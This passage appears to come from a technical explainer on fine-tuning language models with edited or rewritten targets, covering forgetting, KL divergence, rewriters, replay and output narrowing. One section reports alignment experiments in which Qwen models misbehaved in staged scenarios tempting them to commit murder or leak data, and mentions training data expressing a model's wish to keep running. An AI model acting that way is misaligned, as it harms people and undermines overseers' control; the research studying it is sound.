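Training on the reference solutions improved performance on the hard problems more than training on either rewrite did, but it also reduced performance on the other problems the most. Distance from the model's own writing doesn't fully explain these results. If it did, the reference solutions should rank the same on both sets of problems.

Their distance also depends on the measure. Adding deletions and insertions gives 926 tokens, between the two rewrites at 879 and 1,061. The theorem's edit size, which includes padding, is 1,681, the largest of the four. This ordering agrees with the retention results but not with the results on the hard problems.

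A third measure compares the log-probability of the corrected answer with that of the failed attempt, both under the model in training. The minimal edits were 86 nats less probable than the attempts they replaced, and the two rewrites were 372 and 433 nats less probable. The reference solutions were 3,969 nats more probable, partly because they were shorter. For example, a 1,000-token attempt with an average surprisal of 0.4 nats per token totals 400 nats. A 150-token solution averaging 2 nats per token totals 300, so it is more probable even though its tokens are, on average, five times as surprising.

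Deshmukh and colleagues attribute the positive value chiefly to length, and they warn that its standard error is 62% of the value. Length alone seems insufficient, because the 841 dropped tokens would have to average 4.7 nats of surprisal each, and a model's own recent samples seldom have surprisal that high. But the researchers measured the value during training, with a loss that lowers the probability of deleted text, so the failed attempts had probably already become unlikely.

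If that is right, some of the damage may come from making the model's usual reasoning less likely. Most of that reasoning was sound, since the minimal edits could fix an attempt by deleting 116 tokens. The brevity of the reference solutions might also matter, because a model that learns to write less may fail on problems it used to solve at greater length. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from the effect of unfamiliar wording. Training on the reference solutions without making the attempts less likely would help separate them, as would training on reference solutions written out in full.

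### Refreshing the corrections

A minimal edit stays close to what the model would write only until training changes the model. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore compared two schedules. In one, they collected minimal corrections of the untrained model's attempts and reused them throughout training. In the other, the model made new attempts at each update and the editor corrected those.

Across two models and several benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and tool use, accuracy on the hard problems reached 37% with refreshed corrections and about 20% with the fixed set. With refreshed corrections, retention stayed at the untrained level on average. With fixed corrections, it rose slightly for the first 25 updates, fell to 76% of the untrained level by the 50th, and ended at 60%. However, even with refreshed minimal edits, both models lost about 10 points on held-out tool-use problems.

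Much of the harm from the fixed set probably came from repetition. Training ran for 250 updates of eight problems each, or about 16 passes over the 122 GSM8K problems. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B for only two passes over a pool built from 7,962 problems. The fixed corrections then did slightly better than refreshed ones, averaging 55.7% against 52.7% on four mathematics tests, and accuracy on a test of general knowledge barely changed in either case. The comparison is uneven because the refreshed run used only an eighth as many examples, but it shows that two passes over a large pool don't necessarily cause the collapse that occurred with the small one. Yakovleva and colleagues also found that edits collected once did better, in their case on instructions the model had not trained on.

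The gains from refreshed minimal edits extend beyond the training problems, but not far. After training on 501 hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B answered 5.6% of attempts correctly on 127 other hard MATH problems, up from 1.3%. It solved 35.4% of them at least once in 16 attempts, up from 15.0%. On 2,885 hard problems from four other collections, accuracy per attempt rose from 1.1% to 2.0%, but it did not improve on the 199 from the AIME competition. These figures come from one training run, and the researchers picked its best checkpoint using the same problems they report scores on. They picked checkpoints for the competing methods the same way, and those methods all gained less.

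A single run is weak evidence for any claim about this method. The model scored 70.9% on the MATH-500 test before training, and three training runs on MATH problems brought it to 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8%. Only the first run was tested for losses in other subjects, so the second run's effect on other abilities is unknown. The first gained 6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and lost 3 or 4 points on a programming test.

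### Forgetting and the distance a model moves

What a model forgets may depend more directly on how much training changes the model than on the size of the edits in the training text. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured this change. It trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, either by SFT or by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. To measure forgetting, it tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. It also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can.

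Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while leaving the old ones almost unchanged. SFT reached similar performance on the new task only with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics. The comparison covered dozens of models trained with different settings and used each method's best trade-offs between new-task performance and forgetting, so one badly chosen learning rate can't explain the gap.

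Of the quantities tested, the best predictor of forgetting under both methods was the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the *new* task. A curve fitted to this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. This is useful in practice because a developer can measure the divergence without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

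The cleanest evidence comes from a much smaller network that classifies images of handwritten digits. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct, and likewise for odd digits, so the network could be right in many ways. It had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and forgetting meant getting worse at that task. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how much the network's weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%, and changes in its internal activations accounted for 52% to 55%.

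The digit task also made it possible to calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's existing answers. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. How much SFT makes a model forget therefore depends on which of the many correct targets it trains the model towards, and an editor has some choice among those targets.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all distributions that contain only correct answers, the one closest to a model is what remains after filtering its samples. Suppose the canal model credits British engineers 50% of the time, names Lesseps 30% of the time and leaves the builder out 20% of the time. Filtering out the first answer turns the other two into 60% and 40%. The divergence of this distribution from the original is

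$$0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.4 \log\frac{0.4}{0.2} = \log 2 = 0.69 \text{ nats}$$

An editor who always supplies the model's own sentence about Lesseps moves it further, by $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.20 nats. An editor who always writes a sentence to which the model gave a probability of 0.001 asks for 6.9 nats. All three sets of targets are equally correct. (The proof puts the new distribution first in the divergence, while the best predictor of forgetting puts the original model first. On the digit task the two did almost equally well, at 93% and 96%.)

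### A model's own samples can be out of date

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found in *Retaining by Doing* that sampling from a model once, keeping the correct answers and training on them often fails to prevent forgetting. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and trained each on MMLU, on IFEval, which tests compliance with checkable instructions, or on Countdown, which asks for an equation that reaches a target from given numbers. They measured forgetting on the tasks they had not trained the model on, and on a mathematics test and two safety tests.

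The next table gives the average loss, in percentage points, on those other tasks for the two smallest models. A negative number means an improvement. "Own samples" are correct answers the model gave before training, and "another model's answers" are correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Model | Training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Own samples | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
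| Llama 3.2, 1B | Another model's answers | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Own samples | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Another model's answers | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In three of the six comparisons, training on the model's own samples caused more forgetting than training on text from a far larger model. Increasing the size of the trained model did little to reduce forgetting under SFT. After SFT on the larger model's MMLU answers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 11.1 points on MMLU and lost 38.5 on the other tasks. With reinforcement learning, it gained 14.6 points on MMLU and lost nothing on the others.

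These results don't contradict the proof about filtering, because the proof concerns the model's complete distribution of correct answers. Chen and colleagues took five samples per prompt and trained on the correct ones for two passes. SFT on a few fixed texts pulls the model towards those texts, and it can move the model a long way even when the model wrote them itself. After the smaller Llama had trained on its own IFEval samples, its KL divergence from the original was 52.4, compared with 2.6 after reinforcement learning.

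The remedy was to take new samples at the start of each epoch, or pass through the training prompts. The researchers tested this on IFEval and MMLU with the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter Qwen models, keeping correct answers and running ordinary SFT on them. The models matched or exceeded the accuracy they had reached when trained on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Sampling once per epoch also takes much less compute than sampling at every update. The result agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding on chemistry questions, where sampling from the current model and training only on its correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. Lowering the probability of wrong answers therefore isn't what limits forgetting.

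Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of fresh samples with a simulation in which a distribution has one peak for old abilities and another for the new task. Lowering forward KL, as SFT does, drew probability away from the old peak. Lowering reverse KL, which corresponds to reinforcement learning, moved the new peak towards its target and left the old one nearly intact. But when the new task was further away, lowering reverse KL began to cause forgetting too. Fresh samples may therefore protect a model less when the desired behaviour is unlike anything it already does, which is often the reason a developer uses an editor.

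The same experiments cast some doubt on whether KL divergence predicts forgetting in general. Across the small models, its correlation with the losses was only 0.52. It separated reinforcement learning from SFT well, but it didn't reliably rank the two kinds of SFT. When the small Qwen trained on MMLU, using its own samples led to a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while using the other model's answers led to a larger divergence of 9.2 but a smaller loss of 11.9 points. The researchers estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

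### Smaller steps and lighter tokens

*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) argues that much of the loss comes from training too aggressively, and reports that a smaller learning rate removes much of the damage to general abilities. This makes sense because a lower rate shortens each step away from the original model. Some of the loss after training on another model's outputs may also be easy to reverse. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining restored lost abilities.

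Researchers disagree about how much a lower learning rate hurts performance on the new task. When Chen and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth, their models forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy on the target task, even after ten epochs instead of the standard two. The larger Llama's 38.5-point loss came at a rate 20 times lower than the one they used for the small models. A low rate is a sensible first precaution, but the model may still forget.

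The objection does apply to the edit-size experiment. Deshmukh and colleagues used one learning rate for all four kinds of target. That is a fair way to isolate the effect of the target, but a developer who had to use large rewrites would tune the rate for them, and the model might forget less than the table suggests.

*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* also describes token reweighting, which reduces the contribution of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. This is a drawback for minimal corrections, where those tokens often carry the correction. If each token's weight is its probability under the model, the push on "after" in the canal correction falls from 0.98 to about 0.02, while a typical token of the original answer keeps two thirds of its push. A model trained this way would hardly learn who dug the canal. Reweighting would suit a rewrite whose low-probability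 tokens are mostly matters of style.

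## Keeping edited targets close to what the model would write

Some corrections can't be as small as the one in the canal answer. If a model has never solved a problem, or a specialist has written the only good answer, the target may differ from the model's own text at almost every token. Developers can reword such a target, mix it with the model's own outputs, or replace it with feedback on what the model writes. Each method reduces the mismatch but can also weaken what the edit was meant to teach.

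### Restating the answer in the model's words

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from mathematics problems with expert solutions. The model attempts each problem ten times, and if any attempt is correct, a randomly chosen correct one becomes the target. If all ten fail, the model sees the expert's solution and tries ten more times, with instructions to explain the reasoning in its own words. If none of those is correct, the expert's text remains the target.

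On about 48,000 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed the expert's text for 16% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also a 2024 model, for 10%. Plain SFT on the expert solutions raised Qwen's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 21.7% to 23.2%, while SFT on the new targets raised it to 30.3%. Llama's average fell from 15.4% to 11.4% with plain SFT and rose to 19.1% with the new targets. Token reweighting without any rewriting gave higher averages than the new targets did, at 36.6% for Qwen and 22.5% for Llama. Combining reweighting with the new targets gave 42.0% for Qwen and 24.1% for Llama.

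Much of this method is filtering, since 60% of Qwen's targets were solutions it had found unaided. On those problems, replacing the expert's text with Qwen's own solutions cut the average surprisal from 184 to 83 nats. On the problems that needed the expert's help, retelling cut it only from 281 to 259 nats, and for Llama from 342 to 303. These are totals per solution, so the drop per token may be larger if the retellings are longer than the expert's text. Even so, retelling seems to close little of the gap on the problems where the expert's text matters most.

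### Training a rewriter

One possible reason is that the model writes its retelling with the expert's solution in the prompt, so the text is off-policy when the prompt contains only the question, as in context distillation. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a rewriter whose reward depends on the question alone.

The rewriter is the original model with a small set of added weights, the only ones that training changes. It writes ten candidate rewrites of each expert solution. A program checks the final answer, and another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges the reasoning. A candidate that fails either check gets a reward of zero, and one that passes both gets

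$$r = 1 + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\, r_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_{\text{div}}\, r_{\text{div}}$$

where the two $\lambda$ terms are weights. To compute $r_{\text{dist}}$, the researchers take the average surprisal per token under the original model, given only the question $x$:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad r_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\ell - \mu)/\sigma}}$$

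Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\ell$ among the candidates that passed. A candidate gets 0.73 if it is one standard deviation below the mean and 0.27 if it is one above. The last term, $r_{\text{div}}$, rewards a candidate for making the passing set more varied in meaning, which discourages the rewriter from forcing every solution into one template.

The trained rewriter then produces one rewrite for each of 50,000 other problems. The expert's text replaces any rewrite that fails the same checks. This happened for 40% of problems with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, 25% with a 3-billion-parameter one and 23% with Mistral 7B. These rates are higher than in *Mind the Gap*, probably because the rewriter gets one attempt instead of ten and its reasoning must also pass a check.

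The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the two larger models. The general benchmarks exclude mathematics.

| Training | Llama 3B, maths | Llama 3B, general | Mistral 7B, maths | Mistral 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 21.8 | 37.3 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| Self-solving, then retelling | 20.3 | 40.4 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the problems | 19.8 | 43.2 | 13.6 | 36.3 |
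| SFT on the rewriter's targets | 21.1 | 43.2 | 16.5 | 37.6 |

Training on the rewriter's targets kept most of the gain in mathematics and, for the Llama model, removed about three quarters of the loss outside it. The correlations between surprisal and benchmark scores suggest that fit to the model matters, but an ablation gives better evidence. Without $r_{\text{dist}}$, the Llama rewriter passed the checks just as often, but the general score after SFT fell from 43.2% to 39.4%.

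A rewriter can lower a text's average surprisal by adding predictable sentences. Wang and colleagues show three solutions to a problem about numbers in base 8. The expert's solution averages 0.74 nats per token, a retelling from a fixed prompt averages 0.63, and the trained rewriter's version averages 0.44. They say the rewriter's version keeps only the essential steps, but it is the longest of the three and restates the question at the start and the conclusion at the end. If a 100-token solution totals 74 nats, adding 50 tokens at 0.05 nats each lowers the average to 0.51 without making any difficult token less surprising. Padding may still help retention by making the difficult tokens a smaller share of the text, but it doesn't make them easier to learn.

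Training the Llama 3B rewriter took 38 GPU-hours, compared with fewer than 6 for the SFT that followed. A developer can train the rewriter once and use it on several datasets, since one trained on mathematics also worked on logic and medical questions. Nobody has checked the judge that rated the reasoning against human ratings, and the largest model had only 7 billion parameters.

### Scoring tokens and decoding with a hint

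Surprisal alone is an imperfect measure of fit, because some positions in a text are naturally unpredictable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, correct for this by adding the entropy of the model's distribution at each position, which is the surprisal its own samples would have there on average:

$$\varphi_t = \log p_t(y_t) + H(p_t)$$

Suppose the model gives an editor's word a probability of 0.02, which is a surprisal of 3.9 nats. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 50 words, the entropy is also 3.9 nats, so the score (entropy minus surprisal) is zero and the word is no more surprising than a typical sample. If the model instead gives the remaining 0.98 to one other word, the entropy is only 0.1 and the score is −3.8.

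The researchers call their account Distribution Discriminant Theory. They prove that, among scores made by adding to the log-probability a term that depends only on the model's distribution, this one best separates a model's own tokens from others by a signal-to-noise measure. On the model's own samples the score averages zero. For text drawn from another distribution $q$, they give the average as $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, but the definition yields

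$$\mathbb{E}_q[\varphi] = H(p) - H(q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

so their result holds only when the two entropies are equal. The canal editors show why this matters. They name Lesseps 90% of the time, while the model does so half the time. The KL divergence is 0.368 nats, yet both choices score exactly zero because the model finds them equally likely. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a set of targets matches the model's distribution.

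In tests on real data, most tokens scored about the same whether the model or someone else wrote them. A few outliers, often connecting words, accounted for the difference in scores. This suggests that a developer could bring a target closer to what the model would write by changing relatively few tokens.

Hinted decoding tries to do this while the model writes. It runs the same model under two prompts. The imitator sees the question, the reference answer and an example of the model's style, while the plain model sees only the question. At every token, a program mixes their log-probabilities and then rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1:

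$$\log p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\log p_{\text{imitator}} + \lambda \log p_{\text{plain}}, \qquad \lambda = \min(1, \beta H_{\text{imitator}})$$

When the imitator puts nearly all its probability on one token, as it would on "Lesseps" after "Ferdinand de", its entropy is close to zero and its prediction determines the token. When it spreads its probability over several wordings, its entropy is higher and the plain model has more influence. The setting $\beta$ controls the tradeoff between accuracy and fit.

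The method can fail at the tokens it hands to the plain model. If the imitator gives similar probabilities to "after" and "under" at the start of the corrected clause, the plain model may take over and write "British". In mathematics, the imitator could then supply the right final answer after faulty reasoning, and a filter that checks answers would keep the solution. The researchers therefore let the plain model write the final answer alone, so that faulty reasoning tends to end in a wrong answer, which the filter discards.

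*Towards On-Policy SFT* applied hinted decoding only to problems the model got wrong on its first attempt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 33.5% on competition mathematics before training and 30.1% after SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Training on its own correct first attempts gave 33.9%. Adding retold solutions to those raised the score to 35.1%, and adding hinted decoding instead raised it to 36.6%. General reasoning slipped from 61.8% to 60.3% with either addition, so hinted decoding improved mathematics without improving retention. Hinted decoding took 140 GPU-hours, compared with 33 for plain SFT. The paper's March 2026 preprint claims better results than DPO and SimPO, which train on preference pairs, but the abstract listed for ICML 2026 claims only to match them.

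A developer can also keep the edited text unchanged and train the model less strongly towards it. *SoFT* (2026) replaces the one-hot target with the distribution closest to the original model's that gives the demonstrated token at least a minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.3, the target for "after" in the canal answer rises from 0.02 to 0.3, and the target for "British" falls from 0.5 to 0.36. The initial push towards "after" is 0.28, compared with 0.98 for the one-hot target. The model trained this way drifted about a tenth as far from the original as it did under ordinary SFT. But "British" would still be more likely than "after" in the canal example, so correcting a falsehood requires a higher minimum.

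### Mixing in the model's own outputs

If the developer can't reword the targets, adding the model's own answers to unrelated prompts can offset some of the damage. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-32B. The targets were 9,963 answers in which Anthropic's Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make Qwen less self-interested. The researchers measured the effect with staged scenarios that tempt a model to commit murder or leak data, and measured ability with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

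They mixed the Opus answers with 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to generic instructions, a practice called replay. The replay answers made up 23% of the examples.

| Training | GPQA accuracy | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Opus's answers | 48% | about 2% |
| Opus's answers mixed with replay | 69% | 4% |
| Opus's answers, then replay | 71% | 41% |
| Answers in the same philosophy by Qwen itself | 61% | 12% |

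Mixing preserved both the ability and the new behaviour, whereas replay after the main training restored the ability but erased the behaviour. This is probably because replay no longer includes the Opus answers, so training on the old samples moves the model back towards the original. The two replay rows come from separate experiments, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is too large to be noise alone.

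The source of the replay matters too. GPQA accuracy after training was 39% when Claude Sonnet answered the same generic prompts and 72% when Qwen answered them. This control used a single training run.

Part of the original drop in score came from answers the model didn't finish. In another run, which updated all of the model's weights, training on Opus's answers alone reduced the share of questions that got a final answer from 98% to 71%. Replay raised it to 96%. But the model also did worse on the questions it finished, so unfinished answers don't explain the whole drop. A few tokens seem to have caused much of it, because excluding from the training loss the 5% of Opus's tokens to which Qwen assigned the lowest probability raised GPQA from 48% to 63%, with misbehaviour still at 4%. Excluding these tokens works when the aim is to teach an outlook spread over thousands of answers but, like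 token reweighting, it would lose a small correction.

The evidence for replay rests mainly on GPQA, and the researchers didn't test reasoning on prompts resembling the target data.

### Grading what the model writes

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes a method with no fixed target, which builds on earlier work. The model being trained, called the student, writes a completion. A second model, the teacher, computes the probability it would have given each token. The student's reward for that token is

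$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and a reinforcement learning update raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. If the student writes "British" at a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is −3.9. If the student happens to write "after", at 0.02, and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is +3.4. Averaged over the student's samples at a position, the reward is minus the reverse KL divergence.

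As in DAgger, the student learns in contexts it reaches by itself, but the teacher never has to write a correction. In one example, the student answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan with pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The largest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. The final answer gets almost no penalty because it is predictable from the preceding text.

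Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to restore much of the instruction-following ability a model had lost in fine-tuning. SFT on the company's internal documents raised Qwen3-8B's score on questions about them from 18% to 43%, but lowered its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 85% to 45%. Training on a mix of 70% documents and 30% chat answers by Qwen3-8B itself gave 36% on the document questions and 79% on IFEval. On-policy distillation on chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher, then raised these scores to 41% and 83%.

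This repair came after the main training and didn't erase the new knowledge, unlike the late replay that erased a new behaviour. The original model is a suitable teacher for instruction following because it already followed instructions well, but it might undo edits meant to change how the model behaves in conversation.

The researchers also tested whether a model's own outputs are harmless as SFT targets. They sampled answers to chat prompts from Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 1 and trained the same model on them unedited. Instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The updates from unedited samples cancel only on average, and the researchers suggest that the small remainder in each finite batch causes the damage. If a batch contains 64 samples at the point where the model writes "British" half the time, the share with that word typically differs from one half by about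 0.06. Training on the batch shifts the model in the direction of this chance difference, which makes the remaining samples off-policy.

The account is plausible but untested. It fits the observation that the decline levels off as the learning rate falls, because smaller steps reduce the effect of the accidental differences. It also implies that replay itself does some harm, but is worthwhile when it offsets a larger shift toward someone else's text.

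On-policy distillation can only grade tokens that the student writes. If the canal model never mentions Lesseps, no sample is rewarded for the name, even if the teacher assigns it a high probability. Thinking Machines therefore uses SFT first, so that the model can produce new material, and then distillation to refine how the model uses it. Training on an edit that adds the name can serve the same purpose as SFT if it happens before distillation.

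### What an easier target can leave out

If a rewriter made its targets indistinguishable from the model's ordinary samples, the average gradient would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the edits. The targets therefore need to differ somewhat from what the model would write, and the rewriter needs to keep those differences to the places where it is making the intended change.

De la Fuente and Conmy measured this trade-off by having either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite the same answers to make their reasons more explicit. The answers expressed concern for animals in one experiment and a model's wish to keep running in the other. GPT-4.1's rewrites taught both traits more strongly, but the student's rewrites preserved more of its GPQA accuracy. Accuracy fell from about 73% to 67% and 69% with the student's rewrites, and to between 57% and 60% with rewrites by GPT-4.1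 or Claude Sonnet 5. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved accuracy as well as the student's did, so the loss tracked the text's surprisal under the student rather than the capability of the model that wrote it.

Checking that a rewrite keeps the final answer won't reveal what else it dropped. In one training example, a user asks whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider, and the answer recommends moving it outdoors because spiders may have experiences that matter morally. To create a comparison, GPT-4.1 deliberately removed that reason, leaving a version that recommends moving the spider because it avoids a mess. Models trained on answers edited this way showed less concern for animals. A careless rewrite could remove moral reasons by accident, and may also remove expressions of doubt.

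Expert solutions that a model can't restate also have value. When Wang and colleagues dropped them instead of using them as a fallback, Llama 3B's math score fell from 21.1% to 20.3%, though its general score rose from 43.2% to 43.7%.

### Comparing surprisal before and after the edit

A developer can look for these problems before training by running the original completion and the edited target through the model that will be trained, each with only the user's prompt as context. The developer then records the surprisal of every token and adds it up separately for the edited span and for the text on either side. Totals are safer than averages because padding an edit with predictable words lowers its average surprisal.

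The table shows the check applied to the canal answer, with illustrative figures in nats. The vague retelling replaces the faulty clause with "after many years of work by foreign engineers".

| Version | 90 tokens before | Edited clause | 100 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Correction, old suffix | 36 | 44 | 46 |
| Correction, new suffix | 36 | 44 | 40 |
| Vague retelling, new suffix | 36 | 9 | 40 |

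The clause's total rises from 4 to 44 because of the new information and, in part, the editor's word choices. The rise from 40 to 46 in the old suffix may be a problem. If "Those four years of digging" causes it, the model should rewrite the suffix. The text before the edit must have the same total in every version. If it doesn't, the editor has changed something there or the two runs used different prompts.

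The vague retelling scores best on surprisal, but it no longer mentions Lesseps. A low figure in the edited clause may mean that the model had already learned the correction or that the rewrite dropped it, and the developer can tell which only by reading the text. The developer should therefore write down the fact or reason each edit must convey and check that the final target still contains it. When a high figure is hard to interpret, the developer can also measure entropy, as Zhang and colleagues do, to distinguish a strange word from a position where the next word is hard to predict.

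When a rewrite changes nearly every token, it no longer lines up with the original, so the developer can compare totals for the whole answers and inspect the most surprising tokens. If these are names, numbers or steps that the model had missed, they are what the edit is meant to teach and should stay. If they are mostly connecting words and phrasing, the model can probably restate the answer without losing anything.

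## How filtering and editing narrow the range of outputs

A training set can teach a model to give the same answer every time, even if each target is accurate and close to the model's own writing. Filtering changes how often each answer appears in the data, and editing can turn several different answers into one. Some narrowing is welcome because it removes mistakes. Over-sharpening concentrates more probability on a few outputs than their quality or correctness warrants.

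### What a filter does to the distribution

Let $a(x, y)$ be the probability that a filter accepts completion $y$ to prompt $x$. If the model's distribution is $p$, the accepted completions follow

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, a(x, y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, a(x, y)$$

where $Z$ is the acceptance rate, the share of all samples that pass.

A unit test gives a yes-or-no verdict, so $a$ is either 1 or 0. Every completion that passes becomes more likely by the same factor, $1/Z$, which gives

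$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{1}{Z(x)} = -\log Z(x)$$

Rejecting half the samples moves the distribution by 0.69 nats, as in the earlier example of filtering out the British engineers. Accepting one in 10,000 moves it by 9.2 nats. Keeping the best of $N$ samples moves it by at most $\log N$, since no completion can become more than $N$ times as likely. Meta drew 10 to 30 samples per prompt for Llama 3, so keeping the best one moves the distribution by at most 3.4 nats.

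SFT on the accepted samples starts out as reinforcement learning would. At the first step the samples still come from the current model, so the average gradient of their log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_y a(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta Z}{Z}$$

This is the direction in which the acceptance rate rises fastest. A policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning for language models, has the same direction if accepted completions get a reward of 1 and rejected ones get 0. The two updates differ only by the factor $1/Z$, and even that disappears across a set of prompts if the developer keeps every accepted sample, because prompts with a high acceptance rate then supply more of the data. After the first step, SFT on a fixed set moves the model towards $q$ and no further,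 while reinforcement learning keeps drawing new samples and updating the model to raise the acceptance rate.

### Three rounds of the same filter

Suppose the canal model gives three accurate explanations of why the canal mattered. Half of its answers stress the shorter sea route to India, 30% stress Britain's later occupation of Egypt, and 20% stress the debts Egypt ran up. A second model accepts or rejects each answer, and its verdict on the same text varies. It accepts the route answer 90% of the time, the occupation answer 60% and the debt answer 30%. After each round, the developer refits the canal model exactly to the accepted answers and samples again.

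| Model | Route | Occupation | Debt | Acceptance rate | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| After round 1 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| After round 2 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| After round 3 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

The occupation answer loses ground although the judge usually accepts it, because 60% is below the average of 69%. After $n$ rounds the shares are proportional to $p(y)\,a(y)^n$, so each round triples the odds of the route answer against the debt answer. They start at 2.5 to 1 and reach 67.5 to 1. (No single round looks drastic. The judge passes some copies of every answer, so the first round moves the distribution by 0.06 nats, well below the 0.37 that $-\log 0.69$ would suggest.)

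Whether this is over-sharpening depends on why the judge rejects answers. If the debt answer usually contained a mistake, a developer would want it gone. But all three answers are accurate here, and the judge may just favor the most familiar one. The table would look the same in both cases, so a rising acceptance rate doesn't show whether over-sharpening has occurred.

If a filter reliably tests correctness and the model is refit exactly to the outputs that pass, every new sample passes, so a second round changes nothing. The correct answers also keep their relative proportions.

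In practice, answers don't quite keep their shares, because developers train on only a handful of samples. An answer with a 20% share has a 41% chance of being missing from four accepted samples, and if it is missing, the next round starts without it. If a developer refits exactly to $n$ random samples, the chance that two fresh answers differ falls on average by a fraction $1/n$, even with no filter. This happens even though each answer's expected share stays the same, by the cancellation derived earlier.

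Filters can also widen a distribution. If the acceptance rates are reversed, so that the judge passes 90% of debt answers and 30% of route answers, one round of filtering gives shares of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35, and entropy rises to 1.10 nats.

### Edits that merge different answers

An editor can reduce variety without rejecting anything. Suppose the model has eight equally likely, accurate ways of saying who led the digging of the Suez Canal. The entropy of that clause is $\log 8$, or 2.08 nats. If an editor following a style guide changes every version to "after a decade of work under Ferdinand de Lesseps", the entropy drops to zero. Scoring the edited answers one at a time won't reveal the loss, because each answer is still accurate.

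This holds for any fixed editing rule $f$. Two originals can become the same text, but one original can't become two, so

$$H(f(Y)) \le H(Y)$$

with equality only if the rule never merges anything. Corrections of real mistakes have the same effect on a smaller scale. If the model credits British engineers in half its answers and the editor replaces that clause with the same sentence each time, the editor's sentence becomes as common as the mistake was. Writing several versions of the correction avoids this, as does asking the model to word it afresh in each answer. Small edits help too, because the rest of each answer keeps its own wording.

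### When the model is its own filter

Some developers have a model judge its own samples, with no outside check. This gives the model no new information, so it is not obvious why it should help. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposed an explanation called sharpening. A model is often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, and training it on the answers it rates highest makes those answers easier to produce.

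Their theory uses the simplest possible self-rating, the log-probability of the whole completion. Finding the most likely completion is intractable in the worst case, while computing the probability of a given one is easy. The procedure samples $N$ completions to each prompt, keeps the most probable, and runs SFT on those. The number of samples it needs grows in proportion to a coverage coefficient,

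$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

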